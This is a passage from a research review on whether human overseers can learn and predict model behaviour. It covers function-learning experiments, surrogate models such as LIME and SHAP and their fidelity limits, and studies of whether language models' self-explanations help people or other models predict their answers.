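Chang, Malitek and colleagues found in *Early Stage Eye-fixations Reveal Belief-Driven Bias in Correlation Perception* that people's beliefs about two quantities bias their estimates of how closely the quantities are related in a scatterplot. Repetition seems to reduce this bias. In *Repeated Encoding Opportunities Mitigate Belief-Based Bias in Correlation Estimation*, 64 people looked at scatterplots on topics such as commuting time and stress, and the bias was smaller for plots they saw three times.

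Practice does less to correct beliefs about cases outside the training range. Byun's participants learned the curve well but still fell back on prior knowledge for those cases. Feedback on ordinary cases doesn't contradict what people believe about extreme ones, so even years of working with a model may leave those beliefs unchanged.

Practice with several rules can change what form people expect a new rule to take. León-Villagrá and Lucas (2019, *Generalizing Functions in Sparse Domains*) found in two experiments that people who had learned a set of related functions used what those functions had in common to extrapolate new ones from few examples. Someone who has reviewed several of a bank's models may therefore learn the next one faster if it has the same form, but that experience could mislead them if the bank changes to a different kind of model.

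### Choosing the examples

An overseer who can query a model can choose which examples to see. In *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning*, Gelpi, Saxena and colleagues asked 98 adults to study four imaginary drugs. For each drug, participants chose five treatment lengths, saw how well a patient felt after each, and then predicted the result for eight other lengths.

As a group, participants spread the treatment lengths they tested fairly evenly, from very short to very long, and did much the same for every drug. In simulations, this strategy gave better estimates than choosing at random and did about as well as always testing the most uncertain point. People whose choices were closer to even spacing also made better predictions, but Gelpi and colleagues did not assign strategies, so these people may have just been more careful. Fifteen people never tested the upper half of the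 range for at least one drug, and curves remained harder to predict than the straight line.

Testing the extremes lets a reviewer interpolate between known cases instead of extrapolating beyond them. A reviewer who has only seen incomes up to $90,000 doesn't have to guess the rate for $200,000 if they can run the model on that income. Evenly spaced tests can still miss an exception that falls between two test points, such as a special rule for incomes just below a tax threshold.

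A teacher who knows both the rule and the learner's bias can choose more revealing examples. Suppose the learner expects a straight line, and the rule is y = x². At x = 4, 5 and 6, the outputs are 16, 25 and 36. A line through the outer two points gives 26 in the middle, only 1 too high, which the learner could easily mistake for noise. At x = 0, 5 and 10, the outputs are 0, 25 and 100, and the line gives 50 in the middle, 25 too high. For examples spaced d apart, the gap is d². Either set determines the quadratic, but the second makes it much harder to keep believing in a straight line.

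### Rule learners and exemplar learners

When people see the same examples, some look for a rule and others memorise the examples. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, tested whether people tend to use the same strategy across tasks. In an online study, 96 people completed five tasks that distinguish rule learning from exemplar memory, and three tests of working memory.

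In the function-learning task, participants predicted how much of one substance an organism from Mars would release after absorbing another. The correct outputs formed a V:

- output = 229.2 − 2.197 × input, for inputs below 100
- output = −210 + 2.197 × input, for inputs above 100

During 200 training trials, the inputs were between 80 and 120, so the outputs never exceeded about 54. The test included inputs as low as 50 and as high as 150, where the correct output is about 120.

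Herzog and Goldwater analysed the 71 people who had learned the training examples well enough. Only 16 of them continued the V. Another 12 continued it as a zigzag, which fits the training examples equally well but gives an output of about 32 at an input of 150. The other 43 followed neither pattern and mostly gave fairly flat answers within the range they had seen, so Herzog and Goldwater classified them as exemplar learners. As with DeLosh's students, these differences could not be seen from good performance in training.

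People who found a rule in this task were also more likely to find one when sorting pairs of shapes (a correlation of .40) or made-up words (.32), and to match objects in pictures by role instead of appearance (.31). The general tendency to find rules had almost no correlation with working memory (.029), so a working-memory test would be a poor way to select overseers who look for rules.

A single test of rule learning would not be much better. If half of all people were rule learners in each task, a correlation of .40 would give a rule learner in one task about a 63% chance of being one in the other, compared with 50% if the tasks were unrelated. The fifth task fitted the pattern least well. In that task, two foods that each caused an allergic reaction were harmless together, and two harmless foods caused a reaction together. Its correlation with the function-learning task was .24, which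 was not significant, and its correlation with sorting words was slightly negative. This matters for oversight because the fifth task most clearly required people to learn an interaction. A bank would do better to test reviewers on rules like those of the model they will oversee, including cases outside the training range.

Someone labelled an "exemplar learner" may also have been looking for a rule. Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 people about the shapes, and 17 had looked for a rule without finding one. Other experiments they review show that prompting people to compare examples helps them find rules, so training people may achieve some of what selecting them would.

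### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts may be able to learn rules that novices can't, because they already recognise many of the patterns that a rule combines. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

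The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find one, they compared the move sequence AlphaZero chose with worse sequences from its search, and looked for a direction that distinguished them using as few components as possible. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that human games could account for at least as well as AlphaZero's games could.

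Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
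| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this error looks too small. Scores can only change by whole puzzles, so any set of changes that fits these results would give a standard error of at least 0.3.

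Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who studied other positions, so some of the gain may have come from practice with strange puzzles in general. They acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves rather than learning the particular concepts. They did run a control with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less after training on random positions. They had also discarded most of the candidate concepts beforehand, so the result is little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

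The players learned something from four examples of ideas that one of them called "not natural", which is impressive. But they were some of the best players in the world, and they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Even Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the examples of a concept had in common, so a grandmaster who has learned a concept may be unable to explain it to anyone else.

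Expert concepts may also describe only part of how a model works. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones.

### Running a rule without learning it

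Tools can do much of the work that people find hard. A calculator does the arithmetic, though people in the worksheet experiment still made many mistakes with one. Code does the remaining steps too. A reviewer with a working copy of a loan model can get its decision on any applicant without error. For an applicant with six yes-or-no facts, the reviewer can also run the model on all 63 other combinations and see which changes would lead to approval.

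The reviewer would then get a perfect score on forward simulation without learning anything about the model. This is enough for finding out what the model will decide about one applicant, but not for choosing which applicants to check, because a model with many inputs has too many combinations to try, and someone with no idea of the rule won't know where to look. The reviewer is also unlikely to notice if they have entered a fact wrongly or if the copy is out of date, because they don't know what output to expect.

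Tools can help people learn a rule as well as run it. A program could run the model on 50 different incomes and plot the results, so the reviewer can see the curve instead of remembering it. The reviewer would need to repeat this for different kinds of applicant in case the effect of income depends on other inputs. Reviewers could also be asked to predict each output before they run the code. This would show whether they have learned the rule and give them the same kind of feedback that people learned from in the experiments.

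## What does a simple stand-in model tell people about a complex one?

Running a copy of a model gives a reviewer one output at a time, whereas a surrogate, such as a short decision tree or formula, is a rule the reviewer can learn. How much learning it helps the reviewer understand the model depends on where the surrogate and the model differ.

### Building a surrogate

A global surrogate imitates a model across all its inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an early method that sends inputs to a neural network and builds a decision tree from its answers. For a loan model, the tree would imitate the model's approvals, even when the approved applicants don't repay.

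Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted additive surrogates instead. Their method draws one curve hᵢ for each input and chooses the curves that minimise the average of

(F(x) − h₀ − h₁(x₁) − … − hₚ(xₚ))²

where F(x) is the network's output. People can then look at each curve as a graph. As a check, Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia data after sorting measurements such as breathing rate into a few bands. The surrogate received only the original measurements, but its curves still had steps where the bands began and ended.

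A local surrogate imitates the model only near one input. The best-known method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain how a model classified a document, LIME does the following:

1. It makes many variants of the document by deleting random words.
2. It runs the model on each variant z to get an output f(z).
3. It gives each variant a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original document and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
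4. It picks a small number of words and finds the linear formula g on those words that minimises the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

The result is a short list of words with weights. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a formula can be accurate near one input and wrong elsewhere. If the model is highly nonlinear close to the input, there may be no linear formula that is accurate even there.

### Two sources of error

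When there are only two possible outputs, as in the earlier example of a reviewer with a surrogate on a card, two mistakes on the same case cancel. If the surrogate differs from the model and the reviewer misapplies the surrogate, the reviewer still gives the model's output. How often the reviewer agrees with the model therefore depends on how often the reviewer's mistakes and the surrogate's fall on the same cases.

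Suppose a surrogate has 90% fidelity and a reviewer applies it correctly 85% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake never coincide, the reviewer is wrong in 10% + 15% = 25% of cases and agrees with the model in 75%. If the reviewer misapplies the surrogate in every case where the surrogate is wrong, the reviewer is wrong in only 5% of cases, and agreement is 95%. If the mistakes are independent, agreement is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%. If fidelity F and accuracy A are both above 50%, agreement lies between F + A − 1 and 1 − |F − A|.

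The upper end is possible in practice, because a reviewer who knows the model's behavior well might depart from the surrogate mostly when it gives an odd answer. Telling that reviewer to follow the card exactly would reduce agreement from 95% to 90%.

Both figures apply only to the inputs used to measure them. For example, the surrogate might match the loan model for 95% of ordinary applicants but only 45% of unusual ones. If one applicant in ten is unusual, fidelity is 90%. If the bank enters a market where half of applicants are unusual, fidelity drops to 70%, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed. If the reviewer still applies the surrogate correctly 85% of the time, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the surrogate's, agreement drops from 78% to 64%.

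### What an additive surrogate leaves out

Suppose a model sets an applicant's interest rate based only on whether they have paid late and whether they have high debt. All four combinations are equally common. The best-fitting additive surrogate starts at 4% and adds 4 points for a late payment and 3 points for high debt.

| Applicant | Model's rate | Surrogate's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 4% |
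| Late payment only | 7% | 8% |
| High debt only | 6% | 7% |
| Both | 12% | 11% |

The surrogate's rates are never off by more than one point, and it accounts for 86% of the variance in the model's rates. But it is badly wrong about late payments. The model adds 2 points for a late payment if debt is low and 6 if debt is high, while the surrogate always adds 4, so it is off by 2 points for everyone. Tan and colleagues describe the same effect in their own surrogates, whose curves include the part of an interaction that an additive rule can reproduce and leave out the rest.

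In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much of a model such descriptions capture. They took explanations that give each input's effect, added up the effects for new cases, and compared the totals with the model's outputs. Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, the totals accounted for 80% of the variance in the outputs with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs. The figure was 70% for partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of an input, and 54% for LIME.

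Part of that loss came from the curves' scale. LIME's curves were too flat, and after Selbæk and Hammer rescaled every curve to fit the model as well as possible, the three figures rose to 82%, 81% and 76%. The best method still missed nearly a fifth of the variance. They prove that when the inputs are unrelated, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive imitation, and the missing part consists entirely of interactions. Inputs in real data are usually related, so the missing part is only a rough guide to how much the inputs interact.

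They also point out that explaining a complex model additively loses the same information as using an additive model. On the datasets with two possible outcomes, the complex models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% for an additive model trained directly on the outcomes. If reviewers can only use an additive description, a bank might do better to deploy the additive model despite the 1.7-point loss, because the description would then be exact.

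Interactions seem to be common in individual predictions too. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) found them in about 71% of the explanations in its benchmark. This is probably an overestimate, since the method also detected interactions in additive models.

These results are a problem for oversight because the surrogates people learn most easily are additive and nearly linear, so they leave out interactions and bends. People are unlikely to suspect that anything is missing, since those with a linear bias don't expect bends and those who add up separate effects don't look for interactions. The experiments on several inputs showed that adding up separate effects can miss much of the variance. When a surrogate continues a rising curve as a straight line, its output even matches what a person with a linear bias would have guessed, and that person may take the match as confirmation that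 the surrogate is right.

This argument is an inference from two literatures that rarely overlap, psychology experiments on people and measurements of surrogate models. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) came closest to combining them. They gave additive SHAP explanations to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers, and found that participants rated their understanding of the model lower after they had to answer questions about it. This suggests that people overlook gaps in their understanding, but not that they overlook interactions in particular. People do sometimes expect interactions in a familiar subject, which is some evidence against the argument. In the apartment experiments, people who couldn't see the model's weights expected it to take an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms into account.

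An experiment could test the argument. Researchers would build two surrogates with 90% fidelity that are equally easy to apply. One would leave out a simple exception, such as the model rejecting everyone who is self-employed, and the other would leave out an interaction. Each participant would study one surrogate and 40 of the model's real decisions, then mark the new cases where they expected the surrogate to be wrong. If the argument is right, participants should find the exception much more often than the interaction. A control group would see only the 40 decisions, to show whether having a surrogate makes people less likely to notice the interaction.

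### Do surrogates help people predict a model?

Hase and Bansal (2020) compared LIME with four other explanation methods. Anchor gives an if-then rule that almost guarantees the model's output whenever it applies. Prototype shows the known case that a specially built network treats as most similar to the new one. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that eventually changes the output, and Composite combines all four methods. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to people's accuracy. The first two columns and the last two group the same answers in different ways.

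| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, LIME's on income records and Prototype's in counterfactual simulation, and chance alone would produce about one. With 32 participants, the margins of error ranged from about 8 to 13 points, so the study could also have missed useful effects. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct predictions.

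The models in that study were small networks that are now long out of date. In 2022, Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained programs to make the same kind of prediction from the same explanations (*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*). Their results agreed with Hase and Bansal's about which explanations help. This suggests that some explanations fail because they contain too little information about the model, not only because people use them badly.

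Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, found that a surrogate helped people with one task but not another. Their 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was BERT, an early language model. Participants guessed BERT's answer for a review, then edited the review to make BERT less confident in that answer. During training, some saw highlights from a linear surrogate with 88.2% fidelity, along with the 20 words that counted most towards each answer.

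These people were then tested on reviews without the highlights or word lists. Their edits lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 points for people who had seen no explanations, and reversed its answer 32% of the time, compared with 12%. But they guessed BERT's answers correctly only 55.7% of the time, no better than people who had seen no explanations. LIME did not help people with either the editing or the guessing.

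If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, 55.7% agreement and 88.2% fidelity would mean that people applied the surrogate correctly only about 57% of the time, so most of the error would come from the people. This is a rough estimate because Arora and colleagues measured fidelity on reviews downloaded from TripAdvisor but tested people on a different collection, half of it fake. Still, the estimate is consistent with the difference between the tasks. Someone who knows a few influential words can edit a review effectively, but predicting the answer requires weighing all the words together.

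### When the inputs change

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified models on new kinds of input. They trained small language models to close brackets correctly in sequences such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the part of each model that determines which earlier brackets affect the next prediction, leaving the rest unchanged.

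On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original, even when Friedman and colleagues reduced part of the model from 32 dimensions to four. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave different answers. It seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that mattered only for harder sequences.

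Another simplification did slightly better than the original model on sequences nested more than ten deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time. An overseer would have expected too many failures after studying the first simplified model and too few after studying this one.

The same problem appeared in models trained to complete Java code. The simplified and original versions agreed less often in their predictions on other programming languages. For one component involved in repeating earlier words, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language.

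These models were tiny, and Friedman and colleagues simplified the models' internal workings instead of fitting a separate surrogate to their outputs. But the warning applies to surrogates too, since a surrogate that closely matches a model on familiar inputs may not match it on new ones.

### Simplifying an equation step by step

A surrogate usually differs from its model in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which simplification caused a problem. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) separated the simplifications by starting with a model that was already an equation. It multiplies its inputs together, each raised to a power that sets how much that input counts. The full equation for a set of loan data had 42 inputs.

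They measured fidelity by using Kendall's τ to compare how the simplified and full versions rank applicants by risk. Kendall's τ is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They also measured how well each version identified people who defaulted, on a scale where guessing scores 0.10 for the loan data and 0.22 for a second set of credit data.

| Version | Loans: fidelity | Loans: finding defaults | Credit: fidelity | Credit: finding defaults |
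|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 1.00 | .89 | 1.00 | .38 |
| Fewer inputs | .85 | .89 | .82 | .38 |
| Fewer inputs, direction of each effect only | .57 | .64 | .74 | .38 |
| Scorecard: yes-or-no conditions worth 1 to 5 points | .21 | .33 | .38 | .30 |
| Tally: count of yes-or-no conditions | .20 | .30 | .53 | .33 |

Cutting the loan equation from 42 inputs to about six left it almost as good at finding defaults. The short and full versions had a τ of .85, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about 92% of pairs of applicants in the same order. Keeping only the direction of each effect reduced this agreement to about 78% on average, with large differences between repeated runs. Turning amounts into yes-or-no conditions did the most damage, but Lumadjeng and colleagues split every amount at its median, and better-chosen cutoffs might have done less.

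On the credit data, the version that kept only directions predicted defaults as well as the full equation did, but its ranking was noticeably different. A bank could use either to predict defaults, but the simpler version would mislead an overseer who has to predict what the full equation will do.

Fidelity can sometimes be calculated before anyone tests a simplified rule. For the version that keeps only directions, Lumadjeng and colleagues use

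ρ = βᵀΣd / √(βᵀΣβ × dᵀΣd), and τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ

where β lists the fitted powers, d lists their signs (with zeros for dropped inputs) and Σ describes how the logarithms of the inputs vary together. On the credit data, this predicted .73, and the measured value was .74. The predictions were similarly close on two other datasets but failed on the fourth, where many cases had tied scores.

In a survey, 36 people found all the simplified rules easier to understand than the shortened equation. Those with a finance background most often preferred the directions-only version, while AI researchers chose the scorecard or tally 72% of the time, even though these two had lost the most fidelity on the loan data. Nobody had told the respondents how well the versions performed. As with Hase and Bansal's ratings, people can't tell from an explanation's clarity how well it matches the model.

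### When a rough surrogate is good enough

Defenders of surrogates can reply that few people need to predict every output. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's lists showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. People could see from these lists that the model would fail on other text, without needing an exact imitation of it. Similarly, the linear surrogate in the hotel study was good enough for people who wanted to change BERT's answers.

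A rough surrogate is safer if people know where it fails. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how accurate each local formula is and showing users the result. The same researchers also developed Anchor rules, which state when they apply. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) reports that people using these rules predicted new outputs with less effort and higher precision than people using linear explanations. Hase and Bansal found no clear benefit, perhaps because they required participants to answer every question, including those that no rule covered. In one case, the rule for a positive movie review depended on the word "bittersweet", which had been removed from the edited version. The rule was still correct, but it didn't help people with the edited version.

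Specific warnings can work, as the red message about unusual apartments did. But a reviewer who knows only that the surrogate's average fidelity is 90% can't tell which tenth of applicants to worry about. A bank can find the surrogate's past errors by running both models on old applications. To recognise errors on new applications, the reviewer also has to learn a rule for when the surrogate fails.

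In the interest-rate example, one sentence would restore the missing interaction: "a late payment adds 2 points if debt is low and 6 if it is high". The bank can write that sentence only after it has found the interaction.

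## Do a language model's explanations help people predict it?

A bank can't warn a reviewer about an interaction in its loan model until someone has found that interaction. But if the model is a language model, the reviewer can ask it for its reasons. It might reply that it rejected an applicant because a late payment is serious when debt is already high. The reviewer would then expect it to approve the same applicant with less debt, and could check by running it again with the lower debt.

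### The counterfactual test

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of check to test explanations in ordinary language. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then uses them to predict the model's answer to a related question. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the person should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation is false, but it passes the test if the model gives that answer.

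An explanation can also be true and still lead people to predict the model's other answers wrongly. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

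Chen and colleagues measure an explanation's precision, which is the share of related questions on which the model answers as the reader expects. They leave out questions for which the explanation implies no answer, about 41% of a set of general-knowledge questions. On the rest, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not test people without explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations contributed. Readers did follow the explanations, though, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model defend an answer it had not chosen.

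People also rated how plausible each explanation was, and these ratings were almost uncorrelated with precision (about .02). Disagreement between raters can't fully explain this, because their ratings correlated with one another at about .38. So training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make the model easier to predict.

### How much explanations help other language models

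Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since replaced by newer versions. The models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon quit, or whether a car should swerve into one group of pedestrians to save another. Each question was paired with a related one, which in most cases described another real person who differed from the first in at most two facts. Across 7,000 such pairs, a predictor guessed each model's answer to the second question, once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it.

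With explanations, predictors' accuracy on GPT-5.2 rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. Their errors therefore fell from 27.5% to about 18%, which gives a normalized gain of

(0.8205 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) = 0.35

In other words, the explanations removed about a third of the errors, after subtracting any new ones they caused. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37% and was lowest for the smallest models.

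The predictors were five language models, and part of the gain came from correcting their tendency to predict too often that changing a question would change the answer. Without explanations, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. People without this tendency have less to gain from explanations. The two strongest predictors had normalized gains of about 24%, compared with about a third for the others.

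An explanation might also help without revealing anything about the particular model that wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gains.

| Model family | Its own explanations | Explanations by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
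| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider can't see. But the other models' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so the predictors apparently learned mostly why any capable model would give the same answer.

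The averages also include explanations that misled predictors. For each of the ten models Mayne and colleagues checked, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, where the average normalized gain was 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes.

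### Which explanations carry the most information

An explanation of a language model's output can be the model's own account of its reasons, or a description of which parts of the input affected the output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares the two. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. To find the influential parts of a passage, software changed pieces of it and measured the effect on the output. A template then turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy across 1,204 pairs of questions.

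| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| The most influential sentence and its key words | 8 to 9 |
| A justification, written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten to be more fluent | about 2 |
| The most influential words | −1 to 1 |

Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit, and a sentence with key words added was less useful than the sentence alone. Extra detail can apparently make an explanation less useful, even to a language model.

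Again, only part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was specific to the model that wrote it. Llama 3's reasoning improved GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24 points, and its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. Much of the benefit probably came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, for instance that the passage didn't contain an answer.

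Step-by-step reasoning isn't always the most useful kind of explanation for predicting a model. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between reasoning written before an answer and a justification written after it. Mayne and colleagues found that the full reasoning of Qwen models, which averaged 722 words, helped predictors less than the explanations the same models wrote for users, which averaged 135. A loan reviewer would need about three minutes to read 722 words, which is a long time for one application.

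### What happened when people made the predictions

In a post about their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say their measure tests whether explanations "help people predict" a model, but no people took part. Hong and Roth's study, introduced in the first section, did test people. Its 28 volunteers, most of whom used language models often, predicted each of GPT-4's answers twice, first without its explanation and then with it.

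Their accuracy rose by only two percentage points with the explanations, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points. The explanations may therefore have had no effect, but they are unlikely to have raised accuracy by ten points, which is about how much GPT-5.2's explanations helped the AI predictors. This comparison is rough because the questions were different. Some of the two-point gain may also have come from seeing each question a second time.

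The type of question mattered far more than the explanation. When the second question included extra relevant facts, people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 76% of the time without explanations and 82% with them. Other questions changed the conditions behind the first answer. For example, GPT-4 had answered that Oscar statuettes can't replace bowling pins, and the second question was whether they could if someone modified them to the same size, shape and weight. On these questions, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them. Both scores are below 50%, so people had definite expectations that GPT-4's answers often didn't match.

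The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. People did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. If the new question was nearly the same as the old one, they already expected the same answer, so the explanation added little. They were unsure when the new question changed a condition the explanation didn't mention. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess. One person read that carrying mail is less dangerous than some other jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

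Hong and Roth gave the same task to two AI judges, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. The table compares average results with and without explanations.

| Predictor | Questions answered | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 61% → 63% | 61% → 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% → 84% | 44% → 74% | 84% → 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% → 82% | 55% → 72% | 84% → 87% |

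The judges' gains of 30 and 17 points look much larger than people's gain of 2, but the judges could decline to answer, and each refusal counted as a mistake. If they had guessed on those questions and been right half the time, their gains would have been about 15 and 9 points. Those are still well above 2, although the judges also answered many questions that people never saw. The averages are approximate because in a few of the published results, the share of questions answered correctly is larger than the share answered at all, which is impossible.

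### Finding mistakes in a model's reasoning

An overseer may read a model's reasoning to check it rather than to predict the model's next answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The reasoning originally led to the right answer, but the researchers inserted a single error into some examples. Participants had to say whether there was an error and, if so, where.

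| Format | People who preferred it | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

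People liked a plan followed by its execution best, but they caught far more of the errors in plain steps. Each participant judged only one example of each format, either with or without an error, so most of these percentages probably come from about 25 judgments. The false-alarm rates for plain steps and for smaller problems are consistent with 2 mistakes in 26 judgments and 5 in 24, which is weak evidence of a difference. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to attribute to chance.

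Lim and colleagues asked people which step led most directly to GPT-5's answer, and people agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. The study did not ask anyone to predict GPT-5's answers to new questions, but someone who can't identify that step will probably also struggle to tell which change to the question would alter the answer.

In an experiment reported in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students saw the combined reasoning of four language models as a graph, a vote or a debate. They correctly answered 79% to 82% of the questions about it, with no significant difference between the formats. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

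### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Researchers often use language models as stand-ins for people because testing people is slow. For example, one prediction for every combination of Mayne and colleagues' 7,000 pairs and 18 models makes 126,000 predictions, which would take people more than 1,000 hours at 30 seconds each.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether stand-ins use the explanations at all. The stand-ins were four language models, which predicted how other models would label texts, for example by the profession in a biography or the emotion in a message. The labelling models were wrong in half of the test cases, so a stand-in that always chose the text's correct label would score 50%.

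On several datasets, stand-ins scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the labels, without seeing any explanations or examples of the labelling model's decisions. If the labelling model got half the test items wrong, a stand-in must match at least 40% of those mistakes to score 70%, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The stand-ins had apparently solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes.

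Explanations then raised scores slightly for three of the stand-ins but not for the fourth. In one test, the average score was 71.2% with either of two explanation methods, even though one method's explanation of the label "dentist" seems much more useful. It linked the label to words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the other method's explanation listed words that counted against the label, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Explanations helped most on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the stand-ins could not rely as much on their own judgment.

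Replacing the labels with names like "Class 0" prevents the stand-in from solving the task directly, but Poché and colleagues found that explanations can then score well by giving away the hidden labels. The best-scoring explanation stated only that "Class 0" meant "surgeon", without describing how the labelling model decides. The researchers recommend including an explanation of this kind in every comparison, testing more cases that the labelling model gets wrong, and choosing tasks that stand-ins can't solve from general knowledge. Their stand-ins had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might use explanations better.

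People take the same shortcut when they share a model's concepts, as they did with the social media feeds. But a language model standing in for a person may have learned from much of the same text as the model it predicts, and so share mistakes that a person would not make. It could then score well only because the two models are alike.

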